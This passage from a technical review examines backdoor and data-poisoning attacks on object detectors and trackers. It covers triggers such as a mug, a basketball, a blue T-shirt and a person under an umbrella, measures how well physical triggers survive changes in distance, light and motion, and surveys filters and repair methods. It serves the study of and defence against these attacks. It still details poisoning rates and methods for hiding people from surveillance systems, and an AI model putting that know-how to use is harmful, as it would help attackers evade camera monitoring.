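The two attacks work equally well in the corner, so a test only there would have missed the difference. Clean accuracy falls by about two points or less for these goals. It falls by nearly eight points when the attacker wants the detector to report nonexistent objects of random classes, a drop that a buyer might notice.

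These rates are weaker evidence about a real mug than they seem. In the benchmark tests, Liu and colleagues pasted the mug into the images, so no hand or shadow covered it. The comparison also changes both the object and the variety of positions, so it can't show how much the extra views contribute. For the last goal, the formal definition counts an image as a success if even one object in it gets the false label. Because the attack poisons 30 or 70 percent of the data, it suits a dishonest supplier of finished models much better than someone who slips files into a public dataset.

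### A ball that disables the whole detector

Most of these triggers affect the object that carries them or something nearby. *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes an older attack that makes the detector fail across the entire image, wherever the trigger appears. One version floods the output with false boxes, and the other makes the detector treat everything as background.

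Both versions target the objectness score, a detector's estimate of whether a region contains any object. The attacker controls the training but does not change the annotations. An extra loss term pushes the objectness score up or down everywhere in triggered images. The flooding version also makes the false boxes small, so they overlap less and more of them survive non-maximum suppression.

Zhang and colleagues poisoned 10 percent of the data and used a faint chessboard that covered one sixty-fourth of the picture. The table gives mAP on COCO, averaged over stricter overlap thresholds than in the DETOUR table, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

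| Detector | Version | mAP without trigger | mAP with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Unpoisoned | 35.3 | 32.6 |
| | False boxes | 34.5 | 2.1 |
| | Blindness | 34.1 | 8.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | Unpoisoned | 37.4 | 33.2 |
| | False boxes | 35.8 | 0.4 |
| | Blindness | 36.0 | 6.6 |

The unpoisoned rows are a proper clean-model control. The chessboard alone lowers the score by three or four points, and the backdoor accounts for the rest of the drop. But Dunnett and colleagues object to mAP as evidence of disappearance because duplicate or badly placed boxes also lower it, so the blindness scores don't measure what share of objects vanished.

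The flood of boxes also slows the detector down. On a fast graphics card, YOLOv5 normally took 5 milliseconds per image, but with the trigger in view it took 114, or fewer than nine frames per second. A tracker using a 30-frame-per-second camera would have to skip about seven frames in ten. If the trigger instead blinded the detector, every track would lose its box at once, including those of people far from the trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested neither effect on a tracker. An operator would notice a screen that suddenly fills with boxes or empties completely much sooner than one missing pedestrian.

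The physical tests first used flat patterns, including a picture of a basketball. For later tests, YOLOv5 was trained on images to which a diffusion model had added many slightly different basketballs, and a real ball served as the trigger. Averaged over several viewing angles, the flat picture worked in 48 percent of frames and the real ball in 76 percent. Averaged over several distances, the figures were 38 and 75 percent. From straight ahead, the flat picture did slightly better, working in 95 percent of frames, compared with 92 percent for the real ball.

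This fits the idea that varied training images teach a network to recognise an object rather than one picture of it. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training images, because the trigger's shape changed too. A real ball looks round from every side, while a flat picture gets narrower as it turns. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues would have had to show a real ball to the detector trained on the flat picture.

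### A T-shirt that the reviewer never sees

DETOUR and Detector Collapse both require control over training. *TransCAB* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead assumes that the attacker can only contribute images and that the victim checks every annotation before use. The trigger was a shop-bought blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it, and the attack was meant to make the detector miss anyone wearing it.

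The attack exploits the way training software shrinks large images to the detector's input size. An attacker can prepare an image whose content changes when it is shrunk. At full size, the reviewer sees an ordinary scene with a correct box around every object. The shrunken version contains one more person, who wears the blue shirt and has no box. The annotations are therefore clean for the image the reviewer checks, but the network receives an image with one box missing, as in dirty-label poisoning.

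Ma and colleagues trained detectors on 14,041 images from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection, after replacing as few as 20 of them (0.14 percent) with poisoned ones. They tested the attack on 16 videos of real people, totalling 10,798 frames. With three carefully chosen sets of 20 images, YOLOv4 failed to detect people in the blue shirt in 90 to 94 percent of cases on average, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

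Two randomly picked sets of poisoned images gave success rates of 59 and 94 percent. The better set mostly showed people from the front, while the weaker set had more people with their backs to the camera, which hid the bear. The weaker set also drew most of its images from a few scenes. With so few poisoned images, each one has to show the distinctive part of the trigger.

Even the good sets did not work equally well in every video, and in one the success rate was only 52 percent. At that rate, a tracker with a 30-frame buffer would almost never lose an established track if misses were independent from frame to frame. The same 20 images succeeded in only 36 percent of cases on CenterNet, a detector of a different design, but using about 70 poisoned images raised this to 98 percent.

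*TransCAB* depends on the hidden scene matching the visible one in everything except the wearer. When Ma and colleagues hid the wearer in an unrelated picture, the remaining boxes no longer matched the objects in the image that the network received. The detector still missed the person wearing the shirt, but it also missed other people in the frame, and often bicycles. The same training images must include correctly annotated bystanders so that the detector learns to respond only to the blue shirt.

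The attacker must also know how the victim will resize the images. Detectors come with only a few standard input sizes, and *TransCAB* estimates that about 60 poisoned images would cover the three common sizes for YOLOv4.

### A person under an umbrella

*CIS-BA* does without any special object. The trigger is the position of a person relative to an umbrella, which the attacker reads off the boxes in the annotations. If $p$ stands for the person's box and $u$ for the umbrella's, the trigger is present when

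$$u_{\text{left}} < p_{\text{left}}, \qquad p_{\text{right}} < u_{\text{right}}, \qquad u_{\text{top}} < p_{\text{top}} < u_{\text{bottom}}.$$

The trigger requires the person to be no wider than the umbrella and their head to be inside the umbrella's bounding box. It works with any umbrella and any person.

The attacker changes only the annotations. A program searches them for pairs of a person and an umbrella that meet the conditions, then deletes the person's box or changes its class to "stop sign". In COCO it found 1,779 suitable images, 1.5 percent of the training set. The victim then trains the model as usual. People who stand beside an umbrella or carry a closed one keep their correct boxes, so the dataset already contains counterexamples.

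The researchers tested YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 on nine videos filmed with a phone. In six of them, the person stayed under the umbrella while the light, distance or angle changed, and the detectors missed the person in 99 to 100 percent of frames on average. In the other three, the umbrella moved about and the researchers swapped people and umbrellas, and the detectors missed the person in 95 to 96 percent of the frames in which the conditions held. A multi-object tracker that missed someone this often would very probably lose the track within ten seconds. The clean mAP of YOLOv3 fell from 68.9 to 68.6, and that of YOLOv8 did not fall.

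The published video results don't include an unpoisoned detector for comparison, so some people may have gone undetected only because the umbrella hid their heads. The same three videos allow a partial check because they also contain frames in which the umbrella was near the person but outside the limits. The poisoned detectors lost the person in at most 4.5 percent of those frames. Most errors, whether missing a person when the umbrella was outside the limits or detecting one when it was inside, occurred with the umbrella close to the limits.

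*CIS-BA* also gives some evidence that the detector responds to the two objects together. YOLOv3 predicts on several grids, and the backdoor appeared on a coarse grid but not on the finest one, probably because each cell of the finest grid draws on an area too small to include both the person and the umbrella. It is harder to say whether the network has learned the spatial relation between the objects or just the look of a canopy above a body, since swapping two people and two umbrellas is only a modest test of this.

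| Trigger | What the attacker controls | Images poisoned | Physical test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square (*BadDet+*) | Whole training process | 50% | Photographed traffic signs | 60–85% of signs disappear |
| Mug (DETOUR) | Whole training process | 30% or 70% | None in the benchmark results | 91% when all objects should disappear |
| Basketball (Detector Collapse) | Whole training process | 10% | Filmed frames | 75–76% of frames |
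| T-shirt (*TransCAB*) | Some training images | 0.14% | 16 videos | Wearer missed in 90–94% of cases |
| Person under umbrella (*CIS-BA*) | Annotations only | 1.5% | 9 videos | Person missed in 95–100% of frames |

### Too common or too rare

An umbrella attracts no attention, but other people carry umbrellas too. On a rainy day, a street camera with this backdoor would lose track of nearly everyone under one, and the camera's owner might investigate. Wenger and colleagues ruled out triggers such as hands and eyes because these could also appear in a picture by chance and set off the backdoor.

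If the trigger occurs naturally in a share $q$ of images, the chance that at least one of $n$ test images contains it is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If an object appears in one image in a thousand, a test set of 5,000 images has a more than 99 percent chance of including it, but testers may still miss the backdoor. COCO's validation set has 5,000 images, and if they resemble the training images, about 75 show someone under an umbrella. The backdoored detector should have failed on most of these people during the standard accuracy test. Its score barely changed because they are a small part of one class out of 80. Even a two-point loss on the class "person" would lower the average by only 0.025 points. A tester who checked the umbrella images separately would probably have found the backdoor immediately.

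*CIS-BA* reports a false trigger rate only for frames in which the objects nearly matched the trigger arrangement. The rate was zero in some videos and reached 11 percent in one, where YOLOv8 misclassified the person as a stop sign. It excludes people who stand under umbrellas without meaning to trigger the backdoor, although they are more likely to set it off by accident.

An attacker who only changes annotations can't prevent accidental triggering by picking a rarer arrangement, because the trigger must already appear in enough training images. In tests with YOLOv3 on one video, the class-changing attack became dependable only once the poisoning rate exceeded about 0.9 percent, or roughly 1,060 of COCO's training images. An arrangement that common in the dataset is likely to be common in the street. Accidental triggering is less of a problem for an attacker who can add images. Ma and colleagues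 needed to add only 20, so they could choose a particular shirt in a particular colour, which few other people will wear in front of the same camera.

In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) used a traffic cone and a patch of mud as triggers. They attacked networks that detect lane markings for self-driving cars, not objects, and made them shift, remove or bend the detected lanes. They used a diffusion model to add the triggers to 10 percent of the training images. When they checked the clean data for natural look-alikes, they found cone-like shapes in 129 images and no mud like theirs.

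Liao and colleagues don't say clearly which of their two datasets this count refers to. It would be about one image in 680 in the larger dataset, which has 88,000 training images, and one in 28 in the smaller, which has 3,600. Either rate could mislead an attacker, because cones are not spread evenly across roads. A car may drive for months without passing one and then pass fifty at a single set of roadworks. Liao and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 8.2 percent for their method of telling triggers from harmless patterns, but they don't make clear how often such patterns would cause the poisoned network to misplace a lane.

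A trigger such as mud can be rare without looking strange. Liao and colleagues used a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, to look for anything unusual in 100 poisoned images. It flagged 6 percent of those with cones and 3 percent of those with mud. In photographs of real roads, the attack succeeded 57 percent of the time with cones and 62 percent with mud, so the rarer trigger was no less effective. However, rain and traffic can change mud or wash it away.

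An accidental activation exposes a backdoor only if someone can distinguish it from an ordinary mistake, and models that nobody has tampered with make similar mistakes. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examined 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, patterns that can be exploited much like planted triggers. An owner who discovers that a detector misses people under umbrellas may well blame a lack of rainy-day training images rather than a backdoor.

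## Do physical triggers survive changes in lighting, distance, viewpoint and motion?

An attacker controls every pixel of a trigger edited into an image, but a printed shirt or sticker looks different in every frame. The backdoor works only while the network still recognises the trigger. Most measurements of how much change a trigger can tolerate come from tests on detectors, and one early set comes from image classifiers. Two attacks on complete trackers include physical tests, but FSBA's tests consist of two phone videos without a success rate, and the abstract of the dual-trigger study gives no figures for distance, angle or light.

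### What the camera does to a trigger

Distance determines how many pixels the trigger gets. A flat object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ has an image width, in pixels, of

$$s = \frac{fW}{Z},$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length expressed in pixels. For an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, $f$ is about 1,660. A logo 25 centimetres wide then covers 208 pixels at 2 metres and 42 at 10 metres. Detectors usually shrink the image before processing it. At an input width of 416 pixels, a common size for older YOLO models, 45 and 9 pixels remain. At 30 metres the logo is 3 pixels wide, too few to show a picture.

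A single-object tracker partly compensates for changes in distance because it resizes the area around the target to a fixed size. A distant trigger then fills the same share of the crop as a nearby one, but enlarging it can't restore detail that the camera didn't record.

A flat printed pattern looks narrower when it is turned sideways from the camera. At an angle $\theta$, its apparent width is a fraction $\cos\theta$ of its full width, which is 87 percent at 30 degrees, 50 percent at 60 and 17 percent at 80. Beyond 90 degrees, the camera cannot see it. A camera mounted high on a wall makes the print look shorter vertically in the same way.

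The effect of light is less regular. A pixel's value depends roughly on the light falling on a surface multiplied by the share that the surface reflects, so halving the light darkens a shirt and its logo in proportion, and the camera partly compensates with a longer exposure. Very bright or dark scenes cause more trouble. In strong sun, pixels reach their maximum value and different colours merge, while in the dark, sensor noise can be as large as the differences that make up the pattern. Coloured lamps also shift the hue.

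Motion smears the pattern over the distance it travels while the shutter is open. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 4.7 centimetres during an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, almost a fifth of the width of the 25-centimetre logo, but under 3 millimetres during a five-hundredth. Blur is therefore mostly a problem in dim light, when exposures are long, and it harms fine detail much more than a large area of one colour.

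Cloth adds folds, which hide some strips of the print and tilt others. No single rotation or change of scale reproduces that.

### A T-shirt in 19 videos

The main claim that a trigger can survive changes in lighting, distance, viewpoint and motion comes from *Dangerous Cloak* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022). Their trigger was the blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear that was also used in *TransCAB*. They filmed three volunteers, drew boxes around everyone except the person in the blue shirt, and added 502 such images to the training data, about 3 percent of the total. A further 50 images showed the shirt in poor light or far away.

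The test set had 19 videos with about 11,800 frames, all shot on one iPhone 11. None of the people who wore the shirt in these videos appeared in the training images. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack succeeded in the six main scenes.

| Scene | Greatest distance | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 2 m | 90.5% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Corridor, partly backlit | 5 m | 98.1% | 100% | 91.4% |
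| Camera moving around the person | 1 m | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Open air | 7 m | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| Car park entrance, dark to light | 8 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Basketball court, over ten people | 10 m | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |

In two more videos, shot in a crowded, poorly lit canteen, all three detectors missed the wearer in every frame. The wearer was less than 4 metres away and almost facing the camera.

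The fourth detector, Faster R-CNN, resisted poisoned data. Its average was 14.3 percent, rising to 94 percent only when the attacker also controlled the training. Ma and colleagues attribute the resistance to its random sampling of background regions during training. A person without a box counts as background, but the sample often leaves that person out.

These rates are weaker evidence about tracking than they appear. The attack counts as successful in a frame if the reported box overlaps the true one by less than 0.5, so a box around only the upper body may count as a disappearance. ByteTrack would accept a box with an overlap of 0.45 and continue the track.

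How the success rates count back views matters even more. In two videos the wearer's back faces the camera for part of the time, and Ma and colleagues report that the detectors then found the person, as they should when the bear is hidden. Yet they report success rates of 99.8 to 100 percent for one of these videos, in which the camera moves around from behind the wearer. These results can both be correct only if the rates exclude frames where the bear isn't visible. A tracker has to process those frames too. In the other video the wearer makes a full turn in about six seconds, which probably exposes the back for long enough to start a track.

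No unpoisoned detector was run on the trigger videos, though other tests partly fill the gap. When the wearer walked away from the camera at the car park entrance, the detector missed them in only 5 of 661 frames, so the location was not the problem. The poisoned Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in fewer than 12 percent of frames in 14 of 16 videos, which suggests that the shirt doesn't hide people by itself. In the other two videos, both from the car park entrance, it missed the wearer in 81 and 89 percent of frames. Only a test with an unpoisoned detector could show whether the backdoor or the darkness caused those misses.

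Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, released the footage and added tests using three blue shirts with other pictures. The backdoored detector missed the people wearing them in 0.4, 14.5 and 0 percent of frames. The training images included the bear on shirts of other colours, but no blue shirts with other pictures, so training did less to make the detector's response depend on the picture.

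### When a small change is enough

Results from image classifiers had suggested that triggers were fragile. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, with a 3-by-3-pixel trigger always placed in the bottom right corner. Moving the trigger by two or three pixels cut the attack's success rate from 100 percent to below 50 percent. Darkening its grey pixels also weakened the attack sharply, but brightening them had little effect.

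A three-pixel shift equals the full width of the trigger. The result shows that the network had learned a pattern in a particular place. Liu and colleagues list activation at any location as one of three requirements for real-world attacks on detectors. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) found that position also matters in face recognition, where models respond more to triggers near the centre of the face than to those at its edge.

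Li and colleagues proposed making the attack more robust by randomly flipping and shrinking the poisoned images during training. Shrinking the test images by four pixels reduced the ordinary attack's success rate on one network to 1.6 percent, but left the improved attack's at 100 percent. They also printed a few images containing the trigger and photographed them from near and far. The improved attack worked on all of the photographs and the ordinary one failed, but there were too few photographs to give a useful success rate.

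Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors in the Physical World*, found a similar gap in detectors. Poisoning with pasted triggers works well on edited test images but generalised poorly to physical triggers on real traffic signs. Their videos and photographs gave later researchers a common test for traffic-sign attacks.

*Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022) reported that its attack made objects disappear in both digital and physical settings. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated the attack with the detector FCOS, it hid 62 percent of signs in edited images but only 15 percent in photographs. The original evaluation had relied on mAP, which is a poor measure of disappearance.

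### Training for a trigger that changes

The simplest remedy is to vary the size of the trigger in the training images. Dunnett and colleagues showed that this helps using Align, an older attack that puts triggers of one fixed size in the background. Align hid 62 percent of objects from Faster R-CNN when the test triggers were that size, but only 38 percent when they were scaled to each object. After training with random trigger sizes, it hid 61.6 and 61.9 percent respectively. The pattern was the same for FCOS and DINO.

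*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (Qian, Ji and colleagues, 2023) scales the trigger to the bounding box of the person carrying it, so that it shrinks with distance as a real print would. The paper assumes that the attacker trains the detector, YOLOv5, and offers it for download. On edited COCO images, with a tenth of the data poisoned, the scaled trigger succeeded in 86 percent of cases, while fixed-size triggers reached at most 50 percent.

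They then added a form of adversarial training that alternates between two steps. For an image $\hat x$ with the trigger, true annotation $y$ and false annotation $\hat y$, the steps are

$$\Delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\Delta}\big[\mathcal{L}_v(\hat x + \Delta,\, \hat x) - \mathcal{L}_y(\hat x + \Delta,\, y)\big],$$

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_B\big(f_\theta(\hat x + \Delta^{*}),\, \hat y\big).$$

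The first line searches for the disturbance $\Delta$ that most weakens the trigger. $\mathcal{L}_v$ measures how far the disturbance moves the network's internal features, and $\mathcal{L}_y$ is small when the detector finds the person again. The second line adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ until the network misses the person despite that disturbance. The attacker can therefore train for difficult cases without having to guess every kind of weather and light.

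Morphing, a method from Doan and colleagues, pastes objects carrying a photographed real trigger into empty parts of the training images. The attacker needs a prepared collection of trigger photographs, and the scenes must have enough free space.

BadDet+, the attack that Dunnett and colleagues published in January 2026, changes the training objective. For every predicted box that overlaps a triggered object sufficiently, the training program adds a penalty

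$$-\log\big[1 - \sigma(z - \tau)\big],$$

where $z$ is the network's raw score for the true class, $\tau$ is a threshold and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns a score into a number between 0 and 1. A score 3 above the threshold costs 3.05, and a score 3 below it costs only 0.05. Training therefore suppresses every confident box around the object, including duplicates. In some versions the trigger also appears at random places on the object.

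The table compares three attacks in the retest. Each pair of figures gives the share of signs that were hidden, first in edited images and then in photographs of real signs, averaged over fixed trigger positions.

| Detector | Untargeted attack of 2022 | Morphing | BadDet+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 62% → 15% | 13% → 15% | 94% → 60% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4% → 1% | 13% → 8% | 95% → 62% |
| DINO | 28% → 27% | 64% → 55% | 98% → 85% |
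| YOLOv5 | 65% → 38% | 54% → 51% | 93% → 66% |

BadDet+ works best on photographs, but its success rate is 13 to 34 percentage points lower there than on edited images. Its penalty makes the network react more strongly to the trigger but doesn't simulate glare or a slanted view. Morphing hides far fewer signs, but loses at most about 9 points. When the goal was to make a detector report the wrong class, Morphing's success rates were higher on photographs than on edited images for all four detectors. Pictures of real triggers therefore seem to close the gap between edited images and photographs, although Morphing was weak overall in this test.

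The weak results don't necessarily contradict Doan and colleagues, whose footage shows detectors mistaking real give-way signs for speed-limit signs and cars for motorcycles. Dunnett and colleagues adapted the disappearance version to the harder task of hiding signs of any class, and trained it on a different dataset.

### One factor at a time

Distance, angle and light change together in real videos, so it is hard to tell which one made a trigger fail. Qian and colleagues separated these factors by using computer-generated people in simulated scenes. They also added blur and rain to ordinary photographs. The table gives their success rates.

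| Factor | Conditions | Without disturbance training | With disturbance training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (simulated scenes) | 2, 7, 12 m | 92, 17, 13% | 100, 83, 79% |
| Sideways turn (simulated scenes) | 0°, 30°, 60° | 92, 21, 4% | 100, 75, 29% |
| Light (simulated scenes) | Dark, medium, bright | 4, 79, 8% | 88, 96, 58% |
| Motion blur (edited photographs) | Strength 20, 50, 75 | 76, 21, 10% | 81, 34, 15% |
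| Rain (edited photographs) | 50, 150, 250 drops | 74, 71, 69% | 79, 77, 76% |

Training helps most with distance and darkness. Even with training, success rates are lowest under strong blur and at steep angles, where much of the pattern is missing from the image. An unpoisoned detector missed at most 8 percent of the simulated people under the distance, angle and light conditions in the table, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the effect. The rates in the simulated scenes are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests 24 pictures per condition, so the 29 percent at 60 degrees would be 7 pictures.

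Using solid objects as triggers is another way to cope with changes in viewpoint. In *Detector Collapse*, a real basketball worked better across several angles than a flat picture of one. The umbrella arrangement in *CIS-BA* also remained effective as the angle changed.

The T-shirt study has no separate success rates for different distances because people walk toward and away from the camera within each video. Its best evidence on distance and light comes from comparing YOLOv3 before and after the 50 extra training images. Without them, Ma and colleagues measured an average success rate of 85.9 percent, and only 58 percent in one of the basketball court videos. With them, the average rose to 97.9 percent and the rate in that video rose to 100 percent.

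Both T-shirt studies filmed worn shirts, so their results include the effect of folds but don't show how much folding weakens the attack. Nobody has isolated that effect by comparing the same print on a flat board and on a moving body.

Qian and colleagues also printed their trigger, a picture of a face, on a T-shirt and filmed nine videos with a phone. With the full method, the detector missed the wearer in 36 to 78 percent of frames, with an average of 60 percent. The average was 8 percent with the comparison backdoor and 2 percent with an unpoisoned YOLOv5. Few physical experiments include a proper clean-model control like this one. The full method averaged 69 percent in the three videos filmed in rain and 53 percent in the three filmed in sunshine. This agrees with the poor results in bright simulated scenes, but with only three videos of each kind, the difference may be due to chance.

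### Why the studies disagree

The two T-shirt studies used similar detectors, but Ma and colleagues reached an average success rate of 98 percent and Qian and colleagues reached 60 percent. The most likely reason is the difference in training images. Ma and colleagues trained on photographs of moving people wearing the actual shirt, so the images already contained folds, shadows and odd angles. Qian and colleagues pasted a digital picture onto people in existing photographs and added disturbances by computer. Comparisons within each study support this explanation, because a wider variety of training images always raised the success rate on the same test.

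The trigger's size must also matter. The blue of the shirt covers most of a person's upper body, so much of it remains visible when the bear has become a blur. BadDet+ pastes a square whose side is a tenth of the sign's shorter side, kept between 4 and 24 pixels. On a sign 60 centimetres wide, the square would be 6 centimetres wide, which the example camera above would record as 10 pixels at a distance of 10 metres.

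A large area of colour lets a trigger work from farther away, but it also increases the risk that a stranger sets off the backdoor. The 14.5 percent for one of the other blue shirts suggests that the network sometimes reacts to the colour without the bear.

The choice of scenes explains some of the remaining difference between the results. Ma and colleagues never filmed beyond 10 metres and seem to have left out views from behind. In the 2025 version of their study, they criticise Qian and colleagues for testing mostly one person at a time, without crowds or shirts of the same design in other colours. These omissions limit what the lower figure covers, but they don't explain why it is lower, since a single person close to the camera should be an easy case for the attacker.

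The measures of attack success also differ. One counts any overlap below 0.5 as success, which includes shrunken and shifted boxes, while another counts only missing boxes, a separate failure for a tracker.

### What a test on trackers would need

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) review adversarial patches and clothing rather than backdoors, but their five-stage ladder for evaluating attacks can be used for both. They observe that most papers cover only the early stages. The right-hand column applies the ladder to backdoor studies.

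| Stage | What it requires | Backdoor evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Digital tests | One model, success per frame | Most studies |
| 2. Physical tests in the laboratory | A printed or worn trigger at short range | FSBA, TAT |
| 3. Operational variation | Different distances and cameras | Ma and colleagues and Qian and colleagues, each with one phone |
| 4. Persistence over time | Tracking and identity measures | Physical tests in the dual-trigger study, without published rates in the abstract |
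| 5. Several kinds of sensor | Visible light and thermal cameras together, triggers that can be switched on | None |

The largest gap in the evidence is at the fourth stage. Because one detection in 30 or 60 frames can keep a track alive, even a 98 percent success rate per frame does not show whether the track is lost. A useful test would run the tracker on each video and report how many people lost their identity number, how many never received one, and how long the longest gap lasted. A first version of this test could use the footage that Ma and colleagues released.

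Counting tracks also measures the sample size more accurately than counting frames, because the 11,800 frames come from 19 videos and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Even if a trigger had ended the wearer's track in all 19 videos, and the videos were a random sample of real situations, the true success rate could be as low as 85 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

Every test of a physical trigger needs an unpoisoned tracker running on the same footage, and several people should take turns wearing the trigger. Ma and colleagues had five students exchange shirts and found that the effect depended on the shirt, not the wearer, but they showed this in only a handful of still frames, with one detector.

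Differences between cameras matter just as much. The phones in these studies stood roughly at eye level and recorded sharp video. A surveillance camera often looks down from several metres up, through a wide lens, and compresses its video much more heavily to save storage. Compression removes faint detail first, so a coarse pattern should survive it better than a fine one. However, none of these physical tests measures success at different compression levels.

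The T-shirt backdoor might not work as intended at night, when many surveillance cameras switch to infrared lighting and record in shades of grey. Its trigger is a bear on blue cloth, and the training images taught the network to ignore the same bear on black and yellow shirts. In a grey image, the network might fail to react to the blue shirt, or it might react to the bear on any of the shirts. The car park videos don't settle this because they were only dim.

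Thermal cameras, which record heat instead of visible light, need a different kind of trigger. In *Physical Backdoor*, Yin et al. (2024) used temperature as the trigger for a detector that relies on thermal images alone, and reached success rates of up to 98 percent in tests at a traffic intersection and a car park. A system that combines thermal and ordinary video could still find a person who disappears from only one of them.

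The only tests in rain are the three short videos described above, and no study has tested occlusion systematically. An arm, a bag or a passer-by can cover a printed trigger for a second or more, which is long enough for a detector to find the person and for a tracker to start or resume a track.

A person can also hide the trigger, for example under a jacket, and reveal it at a chosen moment. The timing matters for both kinds of tracker, but none of these physical tests compares a trigger worn from the start with the same trigger revealed later.

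## Can a planted backdoor be filtered out of the data or trained away?

Developers who train their own tracker can try to keep poisoned samples out of the training data. Those who buy or download a finished model never see that data, so they can only try to repair the model. Researchers have tested both approaches mostly on image classifiers, less often on detectors, and only in a basic form on trackers.

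### Known sources and correct annotations

Huang and colleagues, who developed BadTrack, advise researchers to get datasets from official sources and to check that a tracker trained on the data matches its published results. Using official sources avoids tampered mirrors, and someone who has to use a mirror can compare the files' checksums with the official ones, if the publisher provides them. Neither step helps if the official release already contains poisoned images. Checking the tracker's results would have missed BadTrack itself, since clean-label poisoning did not lower SiamRPN++'s AUC on ordinary LaSOT videos.

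Reviewers can also find dirty-label poisoning by comparing the annotations with the images. A trusted detector could first flag people whom the annotations omit. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) points out that a visible trigger makes mislabelled pictures easier to find in image classification, because they all share an object such as a pair of sunglasses. *CIS-BA*, which falsifies the annotations of people under umbrellas, should be vulnerable to this check. But large datasets also contain accidental omissions, so a reviewer would have to notice what the missing people have in common.

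Clean-label poisoning such as BadTrack's passes this check because every box is correct. *TransCAB* also passes, because its unannotated person appears only after the software shrinks the image, but reviewers could catch it by inspecting the images at the size the network receives.

### Automatic filters

Most automatic filters assume that each image has one label. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024) uses the standard set-up, in which the attacker gives every poisoned image the same false label. The defender doesn't know the trigger or the poisoning rate, but has a few clean samples for comparison. A filter can then search each class for images whose internal features differ from the rest.

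Filtering can work well under favourable conditions. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tested it on CLIP, a model that learns from pairs of images and captions. Discarding the most suspicious 10 percent of a poisoned dataset and retraining from scratch was an effective defence and hardly affected normal performance.

A street scene with twenty people doesn't fit the assumption of one label per image, and one falsified box among twenty barely changes the features of the whole frame. Examining each box separately doesn't help if the attacker has deleted the box. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) likewise cites the many objects per image, and effects such as vanishing or nonexistent objects, as reasons existing defences are inadequate for detectors. Data for single-object trackers poses a further problem because these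 trackers don't learn classes.

A filter can also search the images for pasted patches without using the labels. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) does this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder is trained on ordinary photographs, so it reconstructs unusual patterns badly. The filter averages the reconstruction error within each square of 25 by 25 pixels and flags the image if the highest average is above a chosen percentile of the errors in a small trusted set.

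Liezenga and colleagues tested the filter on three detector datasets, using patches 25 pixels wide in images 320 pixels wide. It scored 0.94 to 0.97 on AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned image looks more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.53 for 15-pixel patches and 0.50 for 10-pixel ones. Matching the squares to the patch size raised these scores to 0.83 and 0.63.

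When Liezenga and colleagues poisoned 30 percent of the training data for the detector YOLOv10, the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate, 39 percent, compared with 17 to 24 percent for larger patches, though they doubt that such small patches can do much harm. The false labels alone may account for part of the 39 percent, since the poisoned detectors' error rates on clean images were often about as high. BadTrack's chessboard would also be hard to find because, with a square target, it would be 12 pixels wide in a search region scaled to 320 pixels, although its strong contrast would help the filter detect it.

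False alarms do little harm at this stage. If the filter misjudged 5 percent of the clean images and 5 percent of the poisoned ones among the 14,041 training images in *TransCAB*, in line with its overall accuracy on PASCAL VOC, it would catch 19 of the 20 poisoned images and discard about 700 clean ones.

The filter would probably work less well against a T-shirt trigger, because a T-shirt is not an outlier among natural images as a pasted patch is. Liu and colleagues chose a mug as their trigger partly because it fits into natural scenes, and *CIS-BA* changes no pixels. Liezenga and colleagues did not retrain a detector on the filtered data, so it is unclear whether the poisoned images the filter missed could still plant a backdoor.

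### How repair is meant to work

Fine-tuning continues the training on a small set of trusted samples, in the hope that new learning will overwrite the backdoor. At each step, the network's parameters $\theta$ change by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. A good backdoored model already performs well on clean samples, so the gradient is small. The clean samples don't contain the trigger, so the loss doesn't penalise the network's response to it. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of defences for classifiers, describes measurements in which ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed the size of the weights. FT-SAM, a stronger variant, looks for weights that still work well when slightly disturbed, which can move the model further from its starting point.

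Pruning relies on the backdoor occupying neurons that stay idle on clean input. The defender runs clean images through the network, ranks the neurons by activity and removes the least active. Fine-pruning adds a round of fine-tuning to recover lost accuracy. The method fails if the backdoor and the normal task use the same neurons. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) reports classifier tests in which pruning clearly weakened an active backdoor only when it removed so many neurons that normal accuracy also fell substantially.

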